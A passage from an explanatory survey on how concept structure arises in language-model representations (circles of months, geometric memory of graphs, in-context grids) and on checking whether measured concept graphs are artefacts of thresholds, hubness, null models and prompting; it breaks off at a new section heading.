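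One entity also had an extra property that the training text never linked to its closest relative. After training, the models gave the relative a higher probability of having this property than of having properties of more distant entities. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the properties that entities in a category share, so the models must have been using the categories. Clustering the activations of OLMo 2 1B also recovered the whole tree after the new training, but not before.

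However, the models gradually lost the hierarchy when training continued without the sentences about the entities. Larger models also generalised less than smaller ones trained on the same data, in both the Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and the 1-billion and 7-billion versions of OLMo 2. The larger Pythia models memorised the individual facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that this made the categories less necessary.

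## Why would training on text produce this structure?

Much of this structure can come from how often words appear near each other. Writers mention January with February more often than with July, for example, and a model that compresses such statistics into a few numbers per word will place the months on a circle. Researchers have proved this only for simple models. They don't yet know why larger models also learn this kind of structure for facts the models could memorise one by one.

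### From word counts to coordinates

Word-embedding models, such as word2vec, are much simpler than today's language models. They give each word one list of numbers, its embedding, whatever the context. Training pulls two embeddings together if the words often appear near each other and pushes them apart if they rarely do. These models learn nothing else about the text, so any structure in them must come from these co-occurrences.

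Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, describe the result of this training with a matrix M that has one row and one column for every word. For each pair of words, P is the probability of finding them together, and Q is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated:

M = 2(P − Q) / (P + Q)

An entry of M is 0 for unrelated words, 1 for words that co-occur three times as often as chance predicts, and −1 for words that co-occur a third as often. M is therefore the adjacency matrix of a concept graph with some negative weights.

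Training approximately finds embeddings whose dot products match M. (A dot product is a cosine similarity before dividing by the vectors' lengths.) For a vocabulary of 25,000 words, an exact match could require 25,000 numbers per word. With only 1,000 numbers per word, the best approximation keeps the 1,000 eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Each of a word's coordinates is its entry in one of these eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

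A word-embedding model performs a kind of spectral analysis during training. When researchers later compute the eigenvectors of its word similarities and find neat groups, they may be recovering patterns that were already in the word counts.

### Broad distinctions come first

The strength of a pattern can also determine when a model learns it. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives the exact course of learning for a small network that receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. The network has two layers of weights and is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds.

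We can adapt their example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The table of items and properties isn't square, so it has singular values instead of eigenvalues, but a large one still marks a pattern that many items and properties share. If a pattern has strength s in the data and ε in the untrained network, learning it takes a time roughly proportional to ln(s/ε) / s. With ε = 0.001, this gives:

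| Pattern | Strength in the data | Relative time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 1.4 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 2.3 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 2.3 |

The network therefore separates animals from plants well before it separates canaries from salmon. This happens because each layer learns a pattern faster as the other layer's weights for that pattern grow, which widens the gap between strong and weak patterns. A network with only one layer of weights lacks this feedback and learns all four patterns at about the same time.

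Partway through training, the network makes a mistake that appears in none of its examples. Once it can tell animals from plants, but not canaries from salmon, it gives both animals a value of 0.5 for "can fly". The salmon's value falls to 0 only when the network learns the finer distinction. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children's belief that worms have bones. A concept graph of the half-trained network would show two clear groups, even though the network still made wrong predictions about their members.

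Networks don't learn broad distinctions first on every dataset. If birds and fish have properties that tend to exclude each other, the difference between them can be a stronger pattern than the difference between animals and plants, and the network will learn it sooner.

The theory also predicts that groups will be sharper in a network's answers than in its activations. If training starts from small weights, the eigenvalues of the similarities between answers are the squares of those for the activations. In the example, strengths of 2.65, 1.73 and 1 inside the network become 7, 3 and 1 in its answers. Graphs built from answers and from activations could therefore look different even if both reflect the same knowledge.

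### Why the months form a circle

For most sets of words, the eigenvectors of M have to be computed numerically, but there is a formula if the words co-occur in a regular enough pattern. Suppose that how often two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March co-occur as often as June and August. Each month's row in the matrix is then the previous month's row shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. A matrix like this is called circulant, and sines and cosines are always its eigenvectors.

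The four seasons are a smaller example. Let each season have a weight of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it, and 0 with the opposite one:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **winter** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **spring** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **summer** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **autumn** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) returns the same list, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The same is true of (0, 1, 0, −1). Using these two lists as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), four evenly spaced points on a circle. The only larger eigenvalue, 2, belongs to (1, 1, 1, 1), which moves all the seasons by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the shape.

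The twelve months work in the same way. The strongest pair of eigenvectors completes one wave per year and produces the circle. Weaker pairs complete two or more waves per year and add ripples to the circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so Karkada and colleagues predict an open curve for them.

The predicted shapes appear in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. The exceptions mostly have simple explanations. In the word embeddings, "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, whereas Gemma could use context to tell the two meanings apart. The curve for historical years had kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many Wikipedia articles. Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time, which made its activations for 1735 and 1835 similar. Its strongest pattern for US states separated them by the number of tokens in their names rather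 than by geography.

### Removing the links between months

The researchers tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months. According to the paper's abstract, they removed all such sentences. In the experiment, however, they left the text unchanged and set the matrix entry for every pair of months to 0, the value for unrelated words. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word.

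The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their dot products closely matched the deleted entries. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. December and January can end up close together because they appear with similar words, even with no direct link between them.

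The size of the vocabulary makes this structure very stable. The eigenvalues for the time of year grow with the number of seasonal words, while the edit affects only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. The Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far a small change can move the eigenvectors, then implies that the circle will hardly change. This stability also depends on the compression, because embeddings with 25,000 numbers per word could reproduce the edited entries, and the circle could disappear.

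In a smaller test, the researchers used only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again with no direct links between months, and recovered the order of the months. They could not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with number words from "one" to "seventeen", which supports the explanation.

In a concept graph, a strong similarity may therefore come from hundreds of weak links to other words, and doesn't show that the model learned a fact connecting the two concepts.

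### Chords and stars

A regular pattern can produce shapes other than a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry. A symmetry here is a way of rearranging the words that leaves their co-occurrences unchanged, such as moving every month forward by one. If we know all the symmetries of a set of words, the theory gives the possible shapes of their embeddings, and the text determines which of those shapes are strongest.

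The researchers tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving every chord up by the same interval should leave the co-occurrences unchanged, and so should a form of mirror reflection that swaps major and minor chords. If both symmetries were exact, 19 numbers would describe the whole co-occurrence matrix, which otherwise has 300 independent entries. These 19 numbers accounted for 82% of the variation in the real matrix. When the researchers shuffled the chord names 2,000 times, no shuffle came close.

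The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor. In the strongest pair of dimensions, the average cosine similarity between each chord's predicted and actual position was 0.98. The chords around each circle followed the circle of fifths, in which C is next to F and G. A small transformer trained on chord sequences had nearly the same arrangement.

Their other new example uses activations from Mistral Large 2 for 188 stars and constellations. If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the strongest pattern should be a sphere, and the finer patterns should be the spherical equivalent of ripples on a circle. Storan and colleagues found both in the model, and the same order of patterns in five of the seven models they examined. The fit was much looser than for chords. After they grouped pairs of objects into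 10-degree bands, the angle accounted for 49% of the variation in the model's similarities.

They also looked for the sphere in the text of 24 astronomy books. They kept only the four books in which co-occurrence already correlated significantly with position in the sky, then built embeddings from them. The average cosine similarity with the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling the objects. But selecting books that already had this correlation makes the result much easier to get. The result shows that star guides can produce a rough sphere, but it doesn't show that Mistral got its sphere from such books.

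### Facts that have no pattern

Months and chords have regular patterns that a model can use to compress its data. Many other facts have no such pattern. For example, you can't work out the capital of France from the other capitals of Europe. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) found that models often arrange even these facts into a kind of map, although we might expect a model to memorise each one separately.

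Two ways to store a graph are associative memory and geometric memory. In associative memory, each node has an arbitrary embedding, and a separate matrix records which nodes are linked. In geometric memory, the embeddings encode the graph, so nodes a few links apart have similar embeddings. For example, if A links to B and B links to C, an associative memory stores only those two links, while a geometric memory also places A fairly close to C.

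The researchers tested this with path-star graphs, which have a central node and many separate branches of equal length. They trained transformers from scratch to memorise every link in one such graph. For 75% of the branches, they also trained the models to name the first node after the centre when given the branch's last node. They then tested the models on the same task for the remaining branches.

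A model with a lookup table would have to work backwards from the end of the branch, one link at a time, without writing out the intermediate steps. This should be extremely hard to learn. On a branch with ten links, a model that gets nine of the steps right still gives the wrong answer, so training doesn't reinforce the nine correct steps. The number of possible procedures also grows exponentially with the length of the branch. When earlier researchers put a new path-star graph in each prompt instead, models failed even on tiny graphs.

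But the transformers succeeded on memorised graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, sometimes with 100% accuracy. With 5,000 branches, a random guess would be right 0.02% of the time. The embeddings suggest that the model answered in one step by finding the first node closest to the last one, since the first and last nodes of the same branch were more similar to each other than to those of other branches. With frozen embeddings, which force the model to use a lookup table, it failed.

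### Why do models choose a map?

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible reasons and rejected all of them:

- **The questions require it.** The same arrangement appeared in models trained only on single links, with no questions about branches.
- **The model has no room for a lookup table.** With frozen embeddings, the same small models could still memorise all the links.
- **A lookup table is harder to learn.** On a tiny graph, the lookup table formed after two training steps, while the map took about 100.
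- **A map is simpler.** For graphs with few links per node, such as path-stars, a lookup table is at most about twice as complex, and sometimes no more complex at all.

To see where the map comes from, the researchers studied a much simpler model, a version of Node2Vec, which gives each node an embedding and uses dot products between embeddings to predict which nodes are linked. It has no intermediate layer that could hold a lookup table. The embeddings converged to the Fiedler vector and the next few eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, which vary gradually across the graph. For a ring-shaped graph, they formed a circle.

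This happened even when each embedding had 100 numbers, more than the graph had nodes, so the model wasn't short of space. Earlier theories explained the preference for slow eigenvectors by assuming limited space or a penalty on large weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead trace it to the standard way of scoring predictions. During training, the faster-varying eigenvectors gradually disappear from the embeddings, and the updates to the slow ones shrink to zero. Their proof is only partial and relies on what they observed in small graphs.

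Their explanation also doesn't cover transformers, which do have room for a lookup table. The transformers' maps were noticeably messier than Node2Vec's, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect this is because transformers mix the two kinds of memory. No one has shown why training produces a map rather than a lookup table, which facts a model will store in each way, or how much of this applies to models trained on ordinary text.

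In some models' maps, directly linked nodes had very different embeddings, while nodes two links apart had similar ones. The embeddings still encoded the graph, but in eigenvectors that switch sign at every link. A concept graph that joined the nodes with the highest cosine similarity would therefore show almost the opposite of the links the model had memorised. The pattern usually disappeared when the training data also linked each node to itself.

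### Learning a new graph from a prompt

A model can also learn a graph it never saw in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid. They generated a sequence by moving at random between neighbouring words and gave it to Llama-3.1-8B without describing the grid. As the sequence got longer, the model's average activations for the words formed the same grid. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at predicting a valid next word.

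The new arrangement doesn't always replace the one learned in training. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in the wrong order, the two strongest directions in the activations still showed the usual order. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With a long enough prompt, the model still made good predictions, so the strongest structure in its activations wasn't the one the task required.

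Yang and colleagues proved that activations would take on the shape of the graph under an assumption about attention, which mixes each word's activations with those of earlier words. They assume that a word attends to a combination of earlier copies of itself, its neighbours in the graph, all the words in the prompt, and the first token. If so, each layer moves a word's activations towards the average of its neighbours'. Differences between neighbours shrink quickly, while gradual differences across the whole graph last much longer.

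The earlier graph of two triangles shows how strong this effect is. Suppose each layer replaces a word's activations with an equal mix of those activations and its neighbours' average. After ten layers, the contrast between animals and tools is still 34% of its original size, while the next-strongest contrast has fallen below 0.02%. Yang and colleagues prove that, as the prompt gets longer and the model deeper, the fast-varying patterns vanish relative to the slow ones.

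This also explains two details of the original experiment. The model's grid was slightly squashed at the edges because the walk visits the middle more often, and the averages give more weight to frequently visited words. The activations never became identical because averaging removes fast-varying patterns much sooner than slow ones. The theory also predicts that models will ignore occasional errors. When 1% of the moves in the prompt jumped to a random word, Llama eventually stopped predicting invalid moves.

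The proof takes the attention pattern as given. This is a big assumption, because a pattern in which words attend to their neighbours in the graph already contains much of the graph. Yang and colleagues report that their four types account for more than 70% of the attention in real models, but they don't explain how the models learned to attend this way. The proof also leaves out parts of a normal transformer, such as the connections that carry activations past each layer unchanged.

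### Can models use the new graph?

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that models can often make little use of these arrangements. The study tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. When the sequence of words was part of the model's own response, the models reliably continued it with a valid word. They struggled to do so when the sequence was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models' activations matched the graph about equally well in both cases.

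In a harder test, the models had to apply a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", after seeing up to ten examples. Accuracy reached only about 40% in the best cases. It was usually much higher when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so many of the failures came from trouble using the grid rather than trouble learning the rule. The activations also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the original sequence.

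Lepori and colleagues gave the same test to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering. Some of these models did fairly well when the words were on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

There is also evidence that the arrangement has some effect on the next word the model predicts. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that mixed walks on two different graphs. At some mixtures, the model's activations contained both graphs at once, in separate directions. Copying late-layer activations from one prompt to another transferred almost all of the preference for one graph. Pushing the activations in a graph's direction also changed the predictions as expected, while pushing them in control directions did not.

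Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that models both infer the graph and copy moves they have already seen. This is compatible with the failures Lepori and colleagues found, since a model may use the graph to choose the next word but be unable to use it for a different task later in the prompt.

### Where should tidy structure be missing?

Text statistics alone can produce a circle of months, so the circle is weak evidence that a model understands how a year works. The theories also predict which structures a model shouldn't learn, so researchers can test them.

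One prediction is that models will miss categories that are too small or too faint. Saxe and colleagues calculate a score for a category hidden in random data, which they call its coherence:

coherence = signal × (items in the category × features in the category) / √(all items × all features)

The signal is large if the category's features are much more common in its members than elsewhere. At a score of 1 or below, the network doesn't learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a signal of 1, a category with 40 items and 40 features scores 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category with 30 of each scores 0.71, so the network doesn't learn it, even though its members do share features. The exact threshold applies only to this simple network.

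The symmetry theories predict neat shapes only for words with regular co-occurrences, and Storan and colleagues expect many sets of words to have no such regularity. Tools and foods, for example, have no obvious equivalent of moving every month forward by one. We shouldn't expect circles or grids there, and their absence wouldn't suggest that the model's knowledge is disorganised.

The kind of text also matters. The four star guides totalled only 131,000 words, but their co-occurrences reflected positions in the sky. In 17 million words of Wikipedia text, the correlation with those positions was 0.01, because most of the names had other meanings there. A model could read a lot about Mercury and Orion without learning where anything is in the sky. A concept graph's agreement with the world therefore depends on whether writers tend to mention things together for reasons that match the relation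 we care about.

Co-occurrence can also lead different models to similar internal structure. Saxe and colleagues prove that two networks of the kind they study, trained on the same data from different small starting weights, end up with nearly the same similarities between items. If the starting weights are large, these similarities can differ even when the networks produce the same outputs.

Prerequisites are harder to learn from co-occurrence. The matrix M is symmetric, so, like any undirected graph, it doesn't record which of two concepts depends on the other. A model would have to learn this from other features of the text, such as word order or explicit explanations. Karkada and colleagues also don't explain hierarchies of categories. The theory of Saxe and colleagues does produce hierarchies, but its network learns from a ready-made table of items and their properties, which a language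 model would first have to work out from sentences.

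## When is the measured structure an artefact of the method?

A graph can have hubs, short paths and high modularity even if the model's knowledge isn't organised that way. These patterns can come from the rule used to draw the edges, from chance, or from how researchers question the model. Each cause needs its own check, but most of the checks involve running the same analysis on data that has no structure.

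### Choosing a threshold

Many studies link two concepts if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model gives saw and axe a similarity of 0.9, bread and cheese 0.8, axe and knife 0.7, knife and bread 0.6, and cheese and apple 0.5, with all other pairs much lower. The number of separate pieces then depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Pieces | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5 | saw + axe, and four single words |
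| 0.75 | 4 | saw + axe, bread + cheese, knife, apple |
| 0.65 | 3 | saw + axe + knife, bread + cheese, apple |
| 0.55 | 2 | everything except apple, and apple |
| 0.45 | 1 | all six words |

No threshold separates the tools from the foods. A researcher could report three domains with a threshold of 0.65 and two with a threshold of 0.55.

One remedy is to try every threshold. As the threshold falls, *n* words always join into one group after exactly *n* − 1 merges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares models using the edges that cause these merges, which form the minimum spanning tree. For a single graph, groups that stay separate over a wide range of thresholds are more believable than groups that appear at only one.

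The method for choosing which edges to keep can also distort comparisons between models, a problem neuroscientists face when they compare brains. *Analyzing complex functional brain networks* (2013) describes three common approaches: fixing the threshold, the average degree or the density of edges. With a fixed threshold, a model that gives higher similarities overall will have a denser graph. Fixing the average degree removes that difference, but it can include weak links in one graph while cutting strong ones from another.

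Thresholds can also create hubs. In *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019) generated random weights for every pair of nodes. Some nodes tended to have higher weights than others, but there were no groups. When the researchers kept only the weights above a threshold, the networks had short paths, far more triangles than ordinary random graphs, and a few nodes with very many links.

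A small difference between nodes can cause this. Suppose the weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 2, and half of the variance comes from the tendencies of the two nodes each weight connects. In a graph of 1,000 concepts, an average concept would have about 10 links, while a concept whose weights averaged 1 higher would have about 124.

The thresholded networks had no communities, and their clustering coefficient fell towards zero as they grew. So hubs and short paths are weak evidence that a model's concepts are organised, while communities are harder to explain as an artefact of thresholding.

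### Nearest neighbours and hubs

Another common rule links each concept to its *k* most similar concepts. Every concept then has at least *k* links, even if it has little in common with any other, and every separate piece of the graph has at least *k* + 1 concepts.

Sarkar used this rule for both the graph of photos and the graph of captions, and tried only *k* = 15. The weight of each link also depended on its length relative to the typical distance to a 15th neighbour, which removed any difference in overall scale. Sarkar warns that the close match between the two Laplacian spectra may partly come from building both graphs the same way.

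Shuffling the captions wouldn't test this, because eigenvalues don't depend on which caption is at which node. A better test would apply the same rule to unrelated texts, or to random points with a similar spread. If their eigenvalues were just as close to those of the photos, we could conclude little about the two models from the match. Some of roughly the first ten eigenvalues, which matter most for large groups, already differ by up to 30%, while the later ones are nearly equal.

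Nearest-neighbour graphs of activations also have a problem called hubness. With *k* = 10, each concept appears in an average of ten other concepts' lists of neighbours, but a few may appear in hundreds while many appear in none. This happens because distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points. In 300 dimensions, most distances are around 25 and none are below 20. A point slightly closer to the centre than the others can then be the nearest neighbour of many points without being close to any of them.

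Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they compared the models' token vectors by Euclidean distance, most of the top hubs were junk, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia and the placeholder "madeupword0000" in OPT. Comparing short passages of text also produced hubs unrelated in meaning to their neighbours. Cosine similarity doesn't avoid the problem, because it ranks neighbours the same way as Euclidean distance between vectors scaled to equal length.

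The models' predictions also had hubs, but these were useful. Tokens like "the" and "and" were often among the ten most likely continuations, as they should be in English. On one set of texts, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it wasn't. So a hub in a graph of activations may come from the analyst's distance measure and not be a hub in the model's predictions.

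Hubs can distort most measures of a concept graph. They shorten paths and can join otherwise separate groups. According to *scikit-hubness* (2019), a paper about software for reducing hubness, hubs can also spread their labels too widely when researchers classify items by their neighbours.

The simplest check is to count how many nearest-neighbour lists each concept appears in, then repeat the analysis without the most common concepts. Researchers can also use a correction such as local scaling, which adjusts the distance between two concepts according to how close each is to its other neighbours. Or they can link two concepts only if each is in the other's list, which limits every concept to *k* links but may leave some with none.

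### How modular is a random graph?

Researchers search for the division of a graph with the highest modularity, and a large graph has so many possible divisions that some will score high by chance, even though a random division should score zero.

*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) gives an example with 200 nodes, where each pair has a 2% chance of being linked. If you divide the nodes into seven equal groups at random, each group contains about 8 links, compared with about 36 in the best division. By the paper's formula, the best division has a modularity of about 0.49, even though the graph has no real groups.

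Sparse graphs are the most affected. The nodes here have about 4 links each, and with 20 links each, a rougher version of the formula gives a modularity of only about 0.18. Many concept graphs are sparse because researchers remove most of the links before looking for groups, so a modularity of 0.5 may be only weak evidence of real groups.

A fair comparison should also account for hubs. The configuration model is a null model that keeps every node's degree and randomises everything else. One way to sample from it is to pick two edges, such as saw–axe and bread–cheese, and swap their ends to get saw–cheese and bread–axe. After many swaps, researchers run the same search for groups on the new graph, then repeat the whole process perhaps 1,000 times.

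The small graph of three tools and three foods has only 54 possible versions in which every word keeps its degree, so we can check them all. Six of them, including the original, are two triangles joined by a bridge, with a modularity of 0.36. The other 48 have a maximum modularity of 0.12 or 0.20. A random version therefore does as well as the original 11% of the time, so even this clear split could easily be due to chance. Larger graphs can give much clearer results.

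Haim and colleagues used a baseline made by swapping edges to test clustering, and the homophily results still need one. But this kind of baseline is too easy to beat when the edges come from similarities. If A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, the similarity of A and C must be at least 0.62. Similarity graphs therefore tend to contain triangles whatever the data, and swapping edges destroys them.

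It is better to shuffle the data before drawing any edges. In a table of concepts and their features, for example, researchers can shuffle each feature's column separately, then rebuild the graph with the same rule. The same number of concepts will still have wings, but those concepts will be no more likely than others to have feathers. This would also be a good test for networks pruned with TMFG, the filter that gives every network of the same size the same number of triangles.

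### Shuffling the labels

To test whether two graphs agree, researchers can shuffle the names of the concepts in one of them. This leaves both graphs' shapes unchanged and breaks only the match between them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculate the p-value as:

p = (1 + shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (1 + all shuffles)

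If none of 199 shuffles scores as high as the real data, p is 1/200, or 0.005. Gröger and colleagues also rescale the real score so that 0 is the level that only 5% of shuffles exceed and 1 is perfect agreement. If the 5% level is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

Chance agreement between models can be far from zero, depending on the measure. For two unrelated models and 1,024 items, the lists of ten nearest neighbours should overlap by only 1%. Measures that compare all the similarities at once have a higher chance level, which rises with the length of the activation vectors. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so they can appear to agree more for that reason alone.

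Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers between two models. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model form 768 such pairs. Researchers therefore have to repeat the whole analysis for each shuffle, including the search for the best pair.

Gröger and colleagues used this method to test the claim that more capable models are converging on a shared representation of the world. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, a measure based on all the similarities had a correlation with the language model's capability of 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on their overall arrangement.

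You et al. object that this comparison changes two things at once, because nearest neighbours are local and also ignore exact distances. The edges of a minimum spanning tree ignore exact distances too, but they connect all the items. You et al. found that agreement on these edges also survived the correction and generally rose with capability, though it weakened as they required the lengths of the shared edges to match more closely. Although these studies used images and captions, they are a reason to trust the links in a concept graph more than the exact weights when comparing models.

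A very small p-value in a shuffle test shows that two graphs agree more than expected by chance, but not that they agree closely. The same is true of the 954 standard deviations reported by Li and colleagues. The test also assumes that any concept could swap places with any other. With 15 tools and 15 reptiles, a full shuffle mixes the two groups, so two graphs that agree only on the separation between tools and reptiles will easily pass. Shuffling only within each group would test whether the graphs also agree on how the tools, or the reptiles, relate to one another.

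### Eigenvalues from noise

Noisy data can also produce large eigenvalues. Suppose researchers measure 100 concepts in 400 contexts and calculate the correlation between every pair. If the concepts are unrelated and the data is perfect, every eigenvalue is 1. But with only 400 contexts, the 4,950 correlations won't be exactly zero, and these errors spread the eigenvalues out. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the upper edge of the spread:

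upper edge = (1 + √(concepts / contexts))² = (1 + √(100/400))² = 2.25

An eigenvalue of 2 would therefore be no evidence of a shared pattern. More data lowers the edge:

| Contexts for 100 concepts | Upper edge |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4 |
| 400 | 2.25 |
| 1,600 | 1.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.21 |

The law assumes that the contexts are independent. If the 400 contexts come from a few documents, they might contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the edge would be closer to 4. The law is also exact only for very large tables, so an eigenvalue slightly above the edge isn't convincing.

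Researchers in finance have used this test for decades. According to *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023), most eigenvalues of a stock-market correlation matrix fall within the range expected from noise. The largest usually reflects the whole market moving together, and a few others above that range reflect groups of stocks that move together.

The Marchenko–Pastur law doesn't work as well for similarities, which are often all positive. Băbeanu (2021), in *A random matrix perspective of cultural structure*, studied this using matrices of the similarity between people's survey answers, with 100 people in each matrix. Since everyone agrees with everyone else to some extent, each matrix has one very large eigenvalue, which the law can't predict.

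Băbeanu simulated 1,000 sets of people who answered each question in a European survey independently, with each answer as common as in the real data. Four eigenvalues of the real data, not counting the largest, were higher than these simulations could explain. With a cruder simulation that made every answer equally likely, only two were higher than expected, so the number of patterns that seem meaningful depends on the null model.

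### Real groups or repeated questions?

An eigenvalue can be larger than chance would explain and still not indicate a group. The European survey had 144 questions, including 11 about proposals in the Maastricht Treaty. Someone who liked one proposal probably liked the others, so a single shared opinion could count 11 times towards how similar two people looked.

Băbeanu compared two artificial populations to test whether eigenvalues could be used to distinguish them. One contained two groups with opposite views, while the other had no groups but answered questions that overlapped in meaning. When the questions were equally correlated in both populations, the second eigenvalue was the same, apart from sampling error.

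The eigenvectors were more informative, because people contributed more equally to the second one in the population with groups. None of the patterns in the real surveys passed a test for this. They may all have come from overlapping questions, but failing the test doesn't rule out real groups. When Băbeanu simulated groups with both committed and half-hearted members, which is probably more realistic, these often failed too.

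Băbeanu got a clearer answer for the European survey by removing the 60 most redundant questions one by one. Only two of the four unusual eigenvalues were still well above chance afterwards, and these are more likely than the other two to reflect real groups. The method worked because the redundant questions were easy to identify, and Băbeanu doesn't recommend it for every dataset.

Concept graphs based on features can show a group that comes from redundancy in the feature list. A list with "swims", "has fins", "has gills" and "lives in water" counts nearly the same fact four times, which pulls fish together and away from other animals. To check for this, researchers can merge features that almost always occur together and see whether the group remains.

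### How the questions shape the graph

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. It raises each answer's probability to the power of 1/temperature and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model's probabilities for rice, bread and noodles at breakfast are 60%, 30% and 10% in one country, and 30%, 60% and 10% in another. The similarity of the two countries depends heavily on the temperature:

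| Temperature | Probabilities in the first country | Cosine similarity of the two countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78%, 20%, 2% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 47%, 33%, 19% | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the countries are linked at a temperature of 1 but not at 0.5, although the model is the same. Reading the model's probabilities directly at a temperature of 1 avoids this problem. If that isn't possible, a study should at least report its temperature and repeat the measurement at another.

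The list of permitted answers can also change the graph. For example, a country that eats baguettes and one that eats naan share an answer if the list has only "bread", but not if it has separate entries for each. Researchers can test for this effect by merging or splitting some of the answers and rebuilding the graph.

The wording of the prompt can affect even basic features of the graph, such as the number of links per entity in GPTKB. A simple check is to reword the prompt several times and build a graph from each version. If one model's graphs differ from each other as much as they differ from another model's, the study hasn't shown a difference between the models.

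None of these checks shows whether a method finds the right structure, because we don't know a real model's structure in advance. A recovery simulation can show this because it starts from a known network. Aeschbach and colleagues used 250 networks built from a set of 13,486 words to test 54 designs, which differed in the task, the number and variety of words, and the number of answers.

On average, only 28% of the estimates were within 30% of the true value, and for modularity only 24% were. The worst estimate was too high by 7,730%. In free association, links were consistently too weak because even related words often shared few answers.

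The designs were better at ranking networks, for example by which was more clustered. Half of the rankings were acceptable, with a correlation of at least 0.5 with the true order, though about 5% were partly reversed. More answers usually helped. With 300 answers, 49% of the estimates were close to the true value, compared with 12.5% with 3.

The choice of words mattered most when Aeschbach and colleagues used a small set to draw conclusions about the whole network. With words from a single topic, 21% of the rankings were acceptable, compared with 39% for more varied words. A study of animals alone may therefore be a poor guide to how a model organises other concepts.

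The simulation generated answers using rules meant to describe how people respond, and a language model's answers may not follow those rules. But researchers can run the same kind of test for their own study by inventing a network, generating answers from it with about as much repetition as the model's, and checking whether their method recovers the network.

### Checking a new result

When a study reports that a model's concepts are well organised, these checks are worth making in order:

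1. Look for a null model that went through the whole analysis, including any pruning, search for groups or choice of layer. For groups in one graph, the study should have shuffled the data before drawing the edges. For agreement between two graphs, it should have shuffled the labels. If hubs could explain the result, it should also have compared the graph with rewired versions that keep every node's degree.
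2. See whether the result survives other ways of building the graph. The study could halve and double the number of neighbours, try several thresholds, remove the biggest hubs and merge redundant features. The same concepts should stay together each time, since a similar modularity could come from completely different groups.
3. Look for a second method of elicitation, such as asking which of two words is closer to a third after first using free association. The study should also reword the prompts and try a new sample of concepts. It should then compare which concepts are close together, not clustering coefficients or path lengths.
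4. Check whether the graph can predict something new. Before building it, the researchers should set aside some pairs of concepts, then use the groups to predict how similar those pairs are. The predictions need to beat a simple estimate based on each concept's average similarity to all the others. Otherwise, the groups may add nothing beyond the fact that some concepts score highly with everything.

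## Does the graph describe something the model uses?

These checks show that the pattern in a concept graph is really in the measurements, but the pattern may still play no part in the model's answers. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change something inside the model and see what happens to its output. They have to choose which units to change, and they disagree about what the basic units of a model's knowledge are.

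### Features that split

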